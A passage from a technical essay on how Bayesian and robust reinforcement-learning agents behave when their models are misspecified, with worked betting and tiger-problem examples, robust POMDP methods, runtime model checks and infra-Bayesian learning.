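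The guarantee compares values inside the Bayes-adaptive POMDP, where a policy's value is its average over environments drawn from the prior. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs* (2018) notes that the method, like any Bayesian method, needs a prior. A policy with the best average can do badly in a particular environment, even if the prior includes that environment.

For example, suppose an agent can bet or decline in each round. A bet gives a reward of +1 if it succeeds and −2 if it fails, so betting is worthwhile only if the success rate exceeds 2/3. The agent considers two success rates, 0.8 and 0.1, and gives the first a prior probability of 0.1. It sees an outcome only when it bets. At a discount of 0.95, betting forever is worth 8 if the rate is 0.8. Even if a single bet revealed the rate, trying one would be worth $0.1\times 8 - 0.9\times 1.7 = -0.73$. The optimal policy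 under this prior is therefore never to bet. If the true rate is 0.8, the agent forgoes an expected value of 8 and never learns the rate, even though it plans perfectly and realizability holds.

According to Ross and colleagues, the agent's probability distribution over parameters, its *posterior*, converges to the truth for finite sets of parameters and smooth families with finitely many parameters, but this requires a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true value. If several values explain the data equally well, the posterior keeps all of them. They consider this sufficient for predicting future observations, but it can lead the agent to choose very bad actions. A listener with an accuracy of 0.15 hears the same patterns of sounds as one with an accuracy of 0.85 when the tiger is behind the opposite door. An agent whose only data are sounds can therefore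 never learn which of the two accuracies it has. If it settled on 0.15 when the truth was 0.85, it would open the tiger's door 97 percent of the time, for a value of about −511.

Listening gives the agent no evidence about which of the two accuracies is right, so their relative probability stays where the prior set it. The initial counts of five and three make 0.85 about 1,000 times as likely as 0.15. A uniform prior would leave the agent's belief about the tiger at 0.5 for ever, although Ross and colleagues recommend an uninformative prior as a safe choice when no data are available.

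### Where the posterior settles

If the true environment isn't among the hypotheses, the posterior can't converge to it. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions it still ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses. These are the hypotheses closest to the truth in *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For a true distribution $P$ and a hypothesis $Q$, this is

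$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

It is zero if the two distributions are equal, and infinite if $Q$ rules out something that can happen. The divergence appears because Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability it gave to each observation. With independent observations, the logarithm of this product grows by a steady average amount, so the ratio between two hypotheses' probabilities satisfies

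$$\frac1n\ln\frac{\Pr(Q_1\mid x_1,\ldots,x_n)}{\Pr(Q_2\mid x_1,\ldots,x_n)} \;\to\; D(P\,\|\,Q_2)-D(P\,\|\,Q_1)$$

The hypothesis with the smaller divergence gains on the other exponentially.

In the betting game, let the true success rate be 0.5, with the same two hypotheses of 0.1 and 0.8. The agent now sees every outcome, whether or not it bets. The divergence is 0.511 for 0.1 and 0.223 for 0.8, so the posterior settles on 0.8. If 50 of the first 100 outcomes are successes, the data are about three trillion times as likely under 0.8 as under 0.1. The agent then expects to gain 0.4 per bet and bets in every round, but it loses 0.5 per bet on average. If it had settled on 0.1, it would have declined every bet and lost nothing.

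Using L1 distance wouldn't help, because 0.8 is closer by that measure too. The agent's decision depends only on whether the rate is above or below 2/3, and the closer hypothesis is on the wrong side. Replacing 0.1 with any rate between 0.2 and 2/3 would have made the agent decline. The agent would also do better with less data. If it saw outcomes only when it bet and started with even odds, a couple of early failures would make it stop betting permanently.

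If two hypotheses are equally close, the posterior may never settle, and Berk gave an example. This happens in the betting game with hypotheses of 0.2 and 0.8. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four and each failure divides them by four, so the belief keeps moving between near certainty in one hypothesis and near certainty in the other. An agent that starts from even odds and acts on its current belief bets whenever it has seen more successes than failures, and it loses about 0.25 per round on average.

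Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that the posterior concentrates near the closest hypothesis in much larger models, including ones with infinitely many parameters. Their proof requires independent observations, enough prior probability near the closest hypothesis, and a limit on the model's complexity. They roughly interpret the result to mean that the posterior narrows at about the best rate possible for the same model when it is correct. A narrow posterior is therefore not evidence that the model is correct.

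Misspecification can be harmless when the closest hypothesis is right about the quantities that the decision depends on. For example, an analyst who fits a curve may wrongly assume that the errors are normally distributed, and the posterior can still converge to the right curve.

### When the agent's policy selects the data

An agent's observations depend on its actions, so the closest hypothesis can depend on its policy. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, defined an equilibrium for this case. For a single agent that chooses action $a$ with probability $\sigma(a)$, it has two conditions:

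- every action the agent uses is optimal given its belief;
- the belief gives probability only to parameters $\theta$ that minimise $\sum_a \sigma(a)\,D\bigl(P(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid a)\bigr)$.

The sum weights the errors for each action by how often the agent takes it. An action the agent never takes has a weight of zero, so the model can be completely wrong about it without fitting any worse. The conditions also cover games with several players. Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' models are correctly specified and their beliefs are correct.

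The room with the echo shows how learning can lead an agent into such a position. The agent treats its hearing accuracy as unknown but still assumes that sounds are independent. Its prior is equivalent to 100 tests with 85 correct, and it then learns only from the sounds. At first it waits for a lead of two. Two sounds in the same round always match, and under the model, very good hearing best explains this. After about 150 rounds, the estimated accuracy passes 0.96.

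At that point, an agent that plans with its current estimate expects to do better by opening a door after a single sound. The model predicts a value of about 45 for this policy, but the policy earns about −74. The policy the agent used before learning earned −54.8, and listening for ever would have earned −20. With only one sound per round, the agent no longer sees any matching pairs. A single sound comes from the left half the time whatever the accuracy, so the new data fit the estimate perfectly and never correct it.

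An agent's actions may also never converge, a possibility studied in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019). In a simple case, options A and B both succeed half the time. One hypothesis gives A a success rate of 0.5 and B a rate of 0.9, and the other gives the reverse. Failures of B favour the hypothesis under which A is better, and failures of A favour the hypothesis under which B is better, so the agent switches back and forth for ever. It always expects a success rate of at least 0.7 from A or B, so it never chooses a third option with a known rate of 0.65, although that would be better than both.

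### An agent smaller than its world

Designers can respond by adding hypotheses, but there may be a limit to this. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that an agent inside its environment can't hold an exact model of that environment. Such a model would have to include a complete model of the agent, which would already take up as much room as the agent itself. The true environment therefore isn't among the agent's hypotheses, and theorems that assume realizability don't apply.

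Bayes' rule retains one guarantee when no hypothesis matches the environment. If a hypothesis $h$ has prior probability $\pi(h)$, the agent assigns any sequence of observations at least $\pi(h)$ times the probability that $h$ assigns it. The agent's total log loss (the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened) therefore exceeds that of $h$ by at most $-\ln\pi(h)$, however long it runs. Demski and Garrabrant point out that little else is guaranteed without realizability. The posterior can oscillate, probabilities can be badly calibrated, and estimates of averages and hidden variables can be arbitrarily bad.

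The betting agent satisfies the prediction guarantee but keeps losing money. With even prior odds, its total prediction loss is at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ more than that of the better hypothesis. The hypothesis that predicts better is the one under which betting is the best action, so the agent loses 0.5 per round and its total betting loss grows without limit.

The same gap between prediction and action appears in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computable environment and gives more prior weight to those with shorter programs. Its predictions are nearly as good as those of any computable predictor. Demski and Garrabrant describe two optimality results for its actions, and both assume realizability. The first, which is true almost by definition, is that AIXI earns the highest expected reward if the environment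 is drawn at random from its prior. The second is that a modified version that randomises its actions becomes optimal in the long run if some program with access to random numbers can produce the environment.

The choice of prior matters even when it includes every computable environment. Program length depends on the programming language, so there are many such priors. Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that some of them make AIXI behave very badly. Their "dogmatic" prior gives a high probability to environments in which any departure from a particular policy leads to zero reward forever. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and this probability is 0.9. Departing from the policy is then worth at most a tenth of the largest possible value. If the agent expects to earn more than that by following the policy, it will never depart from it, and so will never see evidence against those environments.

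The argument from size shows that some model error will remain, but how much depends on the task. Demski and Garrabrant themselves allow that an agent might know the true laws and starting conditions of its world but be unable to work out their consequences exactly. The argument also concerns a complete model, while many tasks require modeling only a small part of the world. A warehouse robot's model can leave out almost everything, including most of the robot itself, and still predict the next observation well, in which case the simulation lemma still limits the loss.

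Learning without a matching hypothesis is harder when the environment contains other agents that predict the learner's actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses such settings to motivate infra-Bayesianism, which evaluates actions by their worst case over a set of hypotheses.

### What learning can still guarantee

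Some learning theorems allow for misspecification and show what it costs. Li and Yang (2023), in *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning*, consider problems with visible states that an agent faces $K$ times, for $H$ steps each time. They bound its *regret*, the total reward it loses compared with the best policy, by

$$\tilde O\!\left(\mathrm{poly}(dH)\left(\sqrt K + K\zeta\right)\right)$$

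Here $d$ measures the complexity of the set of models, $\zeta$ bounds the misspecification, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. In each episode, the algorithm finds the model that best fits the data so far and surrounds it with a set of plausible models. It makes this set wider than usual to include the best available approximation, since no model is exact. It then follows the optimal policy of the most optimistic model in the set.

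Dividing the bound by $K$ bounds the average loss per episode. The part due to limited data falls as $1/\sqrt K$, while the part due to misspecification stays at $\zeta$ times a factor that depends on the problem. With $\zeta=0.01$, misspecification becomes the larger part after 10,000 episodes, and only a better set of models can reduce that part.

The bound uses the average error over the states that a policy visits, so large model errors in states the agent rarely reaches have little effect on it. Li and Yang also give a version that works without knowing $\zeta$. But they cite a 2019 result by Du and colleagues that a small error in approximating values, rather than transitions, can make the amount of data needed grow exponentially. Li and Yang's agent sees the state, so their theorem doesn't cover the tiger problem or its echo.

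An agent can also change its set of hypotheses as it goes. Chen, Doshi and Zeng (2015), in *Iterative Online Planning in Multiagent Settings with Limited Model Spaces*, studied an agent that shares a partly hidden environment with another agent whose behaviour is fixed. It has a large library of models of the other agent, but planning with all of them takes too long. Their method works as follows:

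1. Choose a few models from the library, and plan with them.
2. Interact with the other agent $N$ times, and update the models' probabilities.
3. Infer the other agent's most likely sequences of actions and observations.
4. Replace the least probable model with the one from the rest of the library whose actions best match those sequences.
5. Repeat until the probabilities stop changing.

Chen and colleagues bound the loss from using the replacement model in place of the true one, on the assumption that the library contains the true one. If the replacement's predictions of the other agent's actions have an L1 error of at most $\eta$ at each of $T$ steps, the loss is at most

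$$\eta R_{\max}\bigl((T-1)(1+3(T-1)|\Omega_i||\Omega_j|)+1\bigr)$$

where $|\Omega_i|$ and $|\Omega_j|$ are the numbers of observations available to the two agents. In their two-agent tiger problem, with six steps and six and three observations, this is $1{,}356\,\eta R_{\max}$. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, no loss can exceed $6R_{\max}$, so the bound is informative only when $\eta$ is below 0.0044. A further result bounds $\eta$ itself from the data. To bring its sampling error down to 0.15 with probability 0.9, the formula as printed requires about 6,200 interactions, but Chen and colleagues used about 100.

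The experiments are more encouraging than the bounds. With libraries of 50 or 100 models, the true model usually entered the small set, and rewards rose. When Chen and colleagues removed the true model from the library, rewards in the tiger problem were lower and rose less steadily, but they were still better than those of the other planners tested. Chen and colleagues suggest that a combination of wrong models can partly stand in for the right one. The models' probabilities stopped changing whether or not the library contained the true model, so an observer couldn't have used their stability to tell the two cases apart.

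### Checks during operation

Bayes' rule compares hypotheses only with one another, so it can't reveal that all of them are bad. A designer can add a check that compares the model's predictions with what happens. The most direct check uses the *predictive likelihood*, the probability that the model assigned to each observation just before it arrived. This check takes little extra computation because the belief update already computes the predictive likelihood as its denominator, $\Pr(o\mid a,b)$.

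In the betting game, a model with a success rate of 0.8 predicts about 80 successes in 100 rounds, with a standard deviation of 4. If the true rate is 0.5, the agent will see about 50. By then the posterior puts nearly all its probability on 0.8, even though the count is more than seven standard deviations below the prediction.

A check that runs all the time needs some care, since even a correct model will eventually produce an unlikely run of observations. One solution is to fix an alternative model in advance and track the ratio

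$$L_n = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{\Pr_{\text{alt}}(o_t\mid h_t)}{\Pr_{\hat M}(o_t\mid h_t)}$$

where $h_t$ is the history before observation $o_t$. If the nominal model is correct, Ville's inequality states that the probability of $L_n$ ever reaching $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. An alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1 percent chance of ever being false. With an alternative success rate of 0.5, the ratio in the betting game reaches 100 after about 21 rounds on average.

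The same check can detect the echo. The nominal model predicts that two sounds in a round will match with probability 0.745. Against the alternative that they always match, the ratio reaches 100 after 16 rounds. The designer doesn't need a full model of echoes, but does have to think of comparing sounds within a round. After about 150 rounds, an agent that also learns its accuracy will open after one sound, leaving no new pairs to compare.

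Another check compares the forecast return with the realised return. In the room with the echo, the original policy opens the tiger's door in 15 percent of rounds, while the model predicts 3 percent. Over 40 openings the agent will meet about six tigers, but under the model, the probability of six or more is about 0.001. The agent can run this check without knowing what is wrong with the model, but it needs a record of the rewards, which an agent that works for a principal often can't observe.

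The accuracy of a forecast is an unreliable guide to the quality of the policy. In Kara and Yüksel's tracking problem, the forecast cost was far too low, but the policy was optimal. The agent that never bets correctly predicts a return of zero, but the best policy's return is 8 higher.

Neither check can reveal errors on histories that the agent never visits. If the nominal model and the true environment agree on every history that the current policy can reach, they produce observations with identical probabilities, so no statistical test can distinguish them. The fixed-policy part of the loss decomposition is then zero, but the optimal-value part can have any size. Checks during operation therefore measure how well the model predicts the results of the current policy, but they do not show whether another policy would do better.

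Rare events cause a similar problem for the current policy. If 1,000 independent runs pass without a disaster, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the probability of disaster is still about 0.003 per run. If a disaster causes a loss of 10,000, the expected loss from disasters could be as high as about 30 per run, even though the recorded runs show none of it.

An unvisited part of the model can be tested only if the agent or someone else goes there. Under its own beliefs, the agent that never bets expects to lose 1.49 on one trial bet, and it has already calculated that the information isn't worth that loss. A designer who suspects that the prior is wrong therefore has to order the trial.

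## Planning for a set of possible models

A designer who can't say which model is right can often say which ones are plausible. Tests may show only that the agent's hearing accuracy lies somewhere between 0.70 and 0.90, or several experts may each propose a different model. *Robust planning* looks for one policy that does acceptably in every model of such a set $\mathcal M$. The *robust value* of a policy is its value in the worst of those models, and the best achievable robust value is

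$$V^{\text{rob}} = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{M\in\mathcal M} V^{\pi}_{M}(b_0)$$

If the true environment is in the set, a policy that attains this value earns at least that much there. The guarantee does not limit the policy's loss relative to the best policy for the true environment, which may earn far more.

### The price of caution

Suppose the listener in the tiger problem has a fixed but unknown accuracy between 0.70 and 0.90. The table gives the values, at $\gamma=0.95$, of policies that open a door once one side leads by two, three or four sounds.

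| True accuracy | Lead of two | Lead of three | Lead of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −45.7 | −12.7 | −7.7 |
| 0.75 | −20.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| 0.80 | 1.7 | 9.0 | 4.3 |
| 0.85 | 19.4 | 16.3 | 8.6 |
| 0.90 | 33.1 | 22.0 | 12.5 |

All three policies do worst at an accuracy of 0.70, so a robust planner compares them only on the first row and chooses the one that waits for a lead of four. No policy earns more than −7.7 at that accuracy, so −7.7 is the best robust value.

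Average rewards over a long run show the same trade. At an accuracy of 0.70, waiting for a lead of four loses about 0.28 per step, while waiting for a lead of two loses 2.36. At 0.85, the cautious policy earns about 0.63 per step and the other earns 1.08. Caution removes most of the loss when hearing is poor, at the cost of about 40 percent of the reward when hearing is as good as the engineer thought. (Without discounting, a lead of five is marginally better than four at 0.70, with a loss of 0.282 per step against 0.284.)

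Critics of robust planning object that it ignores how likely each model is. Suppose the accuracy is either 0.70 or 0.85 and the agent must commit to a lead of two, three, or four. A lead of two has the highest expected value if the probability that the accuracy is 0.70 is below 9 percent, a lead of three if it is between 9 and 60 percent, and a lead of four if it is above 60 percent. A robust planner chooses four in every case, even if that probability is one in a million.

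A less cautious criterion is to minimise the largest regret, where regret is how far a policy falls short of the best policy for the true model. Across the accuracies in the table, the largest regret is 38.0 for a lead of two, 11.2 for three and 20.6 for four, so a lead of three is best by this criterion.

Designers can also account for likelihood by using data to choose the set of models. After 100 tests with 85 correct answers, a 95 percent confidence interval for the accuracy runs from about 0.78 to 0.92. The robust policy for that interval waits for a lead of three, which loses only 3.1 if the true accuracy is 0.85. After 10,000 tests with the same success rate, the robust policy waits for a lead of two, and caution causes no loss.

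### What nature may choose

Researchers often describe robust planning as a game. The agent chooses a policy, and an opponent called *nature* chooses the probabilities that hurt the agent most. The solution depends on how freely nature may choose.

A set of models is *(s,a)-rectangular* if nature can choose the transition probabilities separately for each state and action. If $\mathcal P_{s,a}$ contains the distributions allowed for state $s$ and action $a$, the whole set is the product

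$$\mathcal P = \prod_{s,a}\mathcal P_{s,a}$$

A weaker condition, *s-rectangularity*, requires independence only between states, so nature's choices for different actions in the same state may be linked.

Rectangularity makes planning tractable when the agent sees the state. In the (s,a)-rectangular case, the planner can find nature's worst choice one state and action at a time:

$$V(s)=\max_{a}\Bigl[R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{P\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,V(s')\Bigr]$$

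It repeats this calculation until the values settle, as in ordinary value iteration. Grand-Clément (2026) explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* how both forms of rectangularity lead to efficient algorithms. Without such a condition, finding the optimal robust policy is NP-hard, even if the set is convex.

Rectangularity can be very pessimistic. Suppose that an agent sees one toss of a coin and earns 1 if it correctly predicts the next. It knows that the coin lands heads either 90 percent or 10 percent of the time. If it predicts that the first result will repeat, it is right with probability $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$, whichever coin it has. A rectangular set allows the coin to change between tosses, so the first toss gives no information about the second, and no strategy guarantees a success rate above 0.5.

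Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, use the term *stickiness* for when nature's choices become fixed. They illustrate it with a delivery drone:

- A dented blade causes an unknown but constant drift, so nature chooses once and the choice is fully sticky.
- Wind changes during the flight, so nature may choose again at every step.
- A city tries out positions for its drone monitors and then settles on one, so nature's choice becomes fixed partway through.

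With visible states and an (s,a)-rectangular set, the optimal value is the same whether or not nature must stick to its first choice of probabilities for each state and action. The agent's best policy depends only on the current state, so nature gains nothing by changing its choice when the agent returns to that state. With hidden states, the agent acts on its history, and nature can lower the agent's value by choosing different probabilities after different histories. Bovy and colleagues construct an (s,a)-rectangular robust POMDP in which the agent can guarantee a value of $66\tfrac23$ if nature must choose once, but only $65\tfrac12$ if nature may change its choice.

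The order of moves can matter much more. In another of their examples, the optimal value is 150 if nature moves first and 30 if nature sees the agent's action before choosing. These values fit a problem in which one action earns 300 with probability $p$, the other earns 300 with probability $1-p$, and nature picks $p$ between 0.1 and 0.9. If nature moves first, the agent can earn 150 on average by choosing at random. If the agent moves first, nature gives the chosen action a success probability of 0.1, so the agent averages 30. The state is visible, but the set isn't rectangular because the same $p$ governs both actions.

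These distinctions don't affect the cautious tiger policy. A wrong sound hurts the agent after every history, so the worst accuracy nature can choose is always 0.70, whether or not it can change its choice later. In general, a robust guarantee means little unless the designer states what nature may do and when. A guarantee for fixed models doesn't cover an environment that can change during a run.

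Rectangularity also doesn't remove the difficulty of planning with hidden states. *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) proves that (s,a)-rectangular robust POMDPs are as hard as games between two players with limited views. When states are hidden, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some policy avoids danger with at least a given probability against every choice by nature, although an algorithm can always decide this when states are visible.

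### Searching for a robust policy

If the set is finite and nature chooses once, a planner can adapt the methods for ordinary POMDPs. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, treat the identity of the correct model as a hidden, fixed part of the state, as a Bayesian planner would. But they let nature choose the prior over the models. Their algorithm extends HSVI, the point-based planner that tracks a lower and an upper bound:

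1. Find the prior at which the best of the plans found so far earns least.
2. Run one HSVI search from that prior, which adds plans and tightens the bounds.
3. Repeat until the gap between the bounds at the worst prior is below $\varepsilon$.

The agent then draws one of the plans at random, with probabilities that maximize its worst-case value. The guarantee has the same form as HSVI's, except that the gap applies to the robust value. In the tiger problem, the worst prior assigns probability 1 to an accuracy of 0.70.

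Bovy and colleagues tested the method on problems in which a robot doesn't know which rocks are worth collecting. The robust policies earned nearly as much as policies made for each model separately, and far more than a policy made for the wrong model. But computation time grows quickly with the number of models. With two models, the method took 2 to 5 times as long as solving each model separately, and with four it took 65 times as long. In a wildlife conservation problem with at most five states per model, the algorithm reached its target within an hour in five of seven cases when the models shared the same transitions, but in only one of seven when everything could differ between models.

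Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, handle much larger sets by giving up the guarantee of finding the best policy. A *hidden-model POMDP* is a finite set of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations, one of which is the true environment. The policy is a *finite-state controller*, which has a fixed number of memory states and uses the current memory state and observation to choose its next action and memory state. The method, RFPG, alternates between evaluation and improvement:

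1. Find the model in which the current controller does worst. A verification tool merges the parts that many models share, so it doesn't have to check every model separately.
2. Adjust the controller's probabilities in ten small steps that raise its value in that model.
3. Repeat until time runs out, and return the controller with the highest worst-case value so far.

A change that improves the controller in one model can make it worse in another, so the search may stop before it finds the best controller. But because step 1 accounts for the whole set, the controller's value in every model in the set is at least the reported worst-case value.

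In the introductory example, a robot crosses a small grid with an obstacle in one of three rows while the wind sometimes pushes it off course. A controller made for any one of these positions hits the obstacle at least once on average in at least one of the others. RFPG's controller uses only two memory states to locate the obstacle, and it hits the obstacle with a probability of at most about 2 percent, whichever row it is in.

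Galesloot and colleagues then used six benchmarks, each with between 81 and about 131,000 models. They compared RFPG with two existing planners, which they ran on random samples of ten models because the planners couldn't handle the full sets. Each planner either solved the ten models separately and kept the policy with the best worst-case value, or solved one combined problem in which each model was equally likely. RFPG was also run on the same samples. Every method had an hour, and the results are averages over ten samples. The table shows worst-case values over the full set, scaled so that RFPG trained on all the models scores 1.

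| Benchmark | Models in full set | Best comparison method | RFPG trained on ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles(10,2) | 81 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Network | 140 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Avoid | 1,600 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| Rover | about 6,000 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Obstacles(8,5) | about 12,000 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| DPM | about 131,000 | 0.64 | 0.91 |

RFPG did clearly better than the comparison methods on the three largest sets. On DPM, a version that improved the controller on randomly chosen models instead of the worst one did much worse and fluctuated widely, so searching for the worst case was important there. But on Network and Avoid, some comparison methods did better than RFPG. On Avoid, RFPG did 23 percent better when it trained on ten models than on all 1,600, so the full search stopped well short of the best controller.

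### How much error a policy can tolerate

Robust planning starts from a set of models, but a designer may have no good basis for choosing that set. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) instead have the designer supply a finished policy, a nominal model and the lowest acceptable value. Their algorithm finds the largest deviation $\delta$ in the observation probabilities for which the policy's value stays at or above that minimum in every allowed model.

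The search is simple because a larger $\delta$ allows more models, so the worst-case value can only stay the same or fall. The algorithm tries a value of $\delta$ and calculates the policy's worst-case value. It raises $\delta$ if the policy passes the threshold and lowers it otherwise, halving the remaining interval each time.

In the *sticky* variant, deviations depend only on the state and action and stay fixed. Finding the worst of them can take exponential time. In the *non-sticky* variant, deviations may also depend on the history. For a finite-state controller, Kraske and colleagues prove that the worst deviations need to depend on the history only through the controller's current memory state, and that the problem can then be solved in polynomial time. They applied their implementations to problems with tens of thousands of states, but the implementations approximate the values, and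 the formal guarantees require exact ones.

The tiger problem shows how a designer could use the result. In this example, the nominal accuracy is 0.85 and the threshold is −20, the value of never opening a door. A policy that waits for a given lead beats this threshold exactly when it picks the right door more than 90 percent of the time. Waiting for a lead of two meets the threshold down to an accuracy of 0.75, a lead of three down to about 0.675, and a lead of four down to about 0.634. The tolerances, measured down from the nominal accuracy, are therefore 0.10, 0.175 and 0.216. An estimate from 100 tests has a standard error of 0.036, so even the smallest tolerance is nearly three standard errors.

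That comparison is limited by the quality of the tests, and tests of single sounds can't detect the echo. The non-sticky variant can represent the echo as a deviation of 0.85 after a wrong first sound, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.10.

### Sets that are too narrow or too wide

A robust guarantee can fail if the set excludes the true environment. Every model in the set, with an accuracy between 0.70 and 0.90, treats sounds as independent, so none includes the echo. The cautious policy waits for a lead of four and opens a door after four matching sounds, when the real chance of being right is 0.85. Its return is −39.8, although its guaranteed floor was −7.7. This is better than the −54.8 from a lead of two, but worse than never opening a door.

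If the true environment is only slightly outside the set, the guarantee weakens by a limited amount. When the policy's value in the true environment is within $\Delta$ of its value in some model of the set, the agent earns at least the robust value minus $\Delta$. The simulation lemma can give a value for $\Delta$.

The same dependence on a model appears in proposals to prove advanced AI systems safe. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) propose combining a mathematical world model, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Andrew Dickson (2024) replies in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that such proofs are about symbols, and that nobody has models of complex matters such as human biology that are accurate enough for the conclusions to hold in the real world.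 A proof that covers a set of models weakens this objection only if the set contains the true environment or comes close to it.

Enlarging the set protects against more errors but can make the policy useless. If the tiger listener's accuracy might be as low as 0.50, the robust policy listens forever, because at 0.50 sounds carry no information and any policy that ever opens a door earns less than −20. Listening forever earns −20 even if the true accuracy is 0.90, where opening a door at a lead of two would earn 33.1.

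Sometimes the worst case is so bad that many policies do equally well in it. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to choose between them. One policy *strictly dominates* another if it does at least as well in every model of the set and better in at least one. A *best-effort* policy is one that no other policy strictly dominates.

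In their example, an agent tries to get from a state with no reward to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. One action succeeds with probability $\xi$ and the other with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ is between 0 and 0.5. If $\xi$ is zero, neither action works, so every policy has a robust value of zero. For every other $\xi$, the second action is better, so only the policy that always chooses it is best-effort. At $\xi=0.25$ and a discount of 0.9, that policy is worth 4.5, while always choosing the first action is worth 2.9.

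Abate and colleagues prove that a policy that is both optimal in the worst case and best-effort always exists, and that finding one takes little more computation than ordinary robust value iteration. Their results apply when states are visible and the set of models is s-rectangular. The criterion reduces needless pessimism only when several policies tie for the best worst-case value, because it does not allow a loss in worst-case value in exchange for better performance under other models.

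At a discount of 0.95, the tiger problem with accuracies from 0.70 to 0.90 has no tie. Every sequence of sounds is possible at an accuracy of 0.70, so any policy that ever departs from waiting for a lead of four earns less than −7.7 at that accuracy. The robust agent therefore keeps waiting for a lead of four, even after thousands of sounds that point to an accuracy of 0.90.

If the designer instead measures average reward over an unlimited run, the reward lost while learning does not affect the average. An agent that estimates its accuracy from how often sounds agree, then uses the best lead for that estimate, does as well as possible in the long run at every accuracy in the set. An agent that always waits for a lead of five does just as well at 0.70 but worse at 0.85, so the learning agent strictly dominates it. This argument holds only if the accuracy stays fixed. If accuracy fell from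 0.90 to 0.70 after the agent had settled on a lead of two, the agent would lose 2.36 per step until it corrected its estimate.

### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, builds robust evaluation into learning. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is a single probability distribution over observations. In the simplest case, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of such distributions, and the agent evaluates a policy by its lowest expected reward across the set. The agent can assign prior probabilities to hypotheses and average over them, but it doesn't average over the distributions within a hypothesis.

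A hypothesis can therefore describe part of the environment and leave the rest open. For the tiger problem, one hypothesis could be that the first sound in each round is right with probability 0.85, with no restriction on later sounds. Both independent sounds and echoes satisfy it. Later sounds might only repeat the first, and a belief of 0.85 isn't enough to justify opening a door, so the best policy under this hypothesis is to listen forever. This policy earns −20 in the room with the echo, which is the best possible value there, even though the designer never described an echo. But if the sounds are independent, the agent earns 39.4 less than it could.

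Learning with such sets requires a different update rule. Suppose an observation has probability one half in both model A and model B. If it occurs, the agent chooses between action $x$, which earns 10 in A and 0 in B, and action $y$, which earns 4 in both. If it doesn't occur, the agent receives 0 in A and 20 in B. A plan to choose $x$ is worth 5 in A and 10 in B, and a plan to choose $y$ is worth 2 in A and 12 in B, so the plan to choose $x$ has the better worst case.

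After the observation, an agent that considered only the remaining rewards would switch to $y$, because $x$ might now earn 0. The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by adding to each model's value the expected reward from the branch that didn't occur, which is 0 for A and 10 for B. The remaining rewards are still weighted by one half, so $x$ is again worth 5 in A and 10 in B, and the agent keeps to its plan.

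Infra-Bayesian regret results compare the agent with the best guarantee available to someone who knows the correct hypothesis $h$ but not which distribution in $h$ is true. The regret of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\max_{\pi'}\min_{\mu\in h}V^{\pi'}_{\mu}-\min_{\mu\in h}V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

A class of hypotheses is *learnable* if some policy makes this regret, averaged per step, go to zero for every $h$ in the class as the agent becomes more patient. If the true environment fits one of these hypotheses, the agent then eventually earns at least that hypothesis's guaranteed average reward, which is −1 per step for the hypothesis about first sounds. This requires only that some partial description be correct, which is a weaker condition than realizability. The guarantee is also weaker, because the agent may earn much less than the best policy for the actual environment would. Requiring learnability also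 excludes many problems in which one mistake does permanent damage.

Aryal and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian learner and tested it on problems in which the state never changes. With a single distribution in its hypothesis, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent. They then gave it a choice between two arms whose success rates could change at every step, within 0.3 to 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 to 0.8 for the second. It always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Its regret can reach 0.3 per step, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always chooses the first. The Bayesian agents in this test were certain of a single pair of success rates, each at an end of its allowed range. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

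In a second test, the environment depended on a prediction of the agent's policy. A closed box contained 10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and was empty otherwise. An open box always contained 1. The agent followed the best policy, taking only the closed box when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55. It was given the payoffs and the accuracy, so the test covered its evaluation of policies but not its learning.

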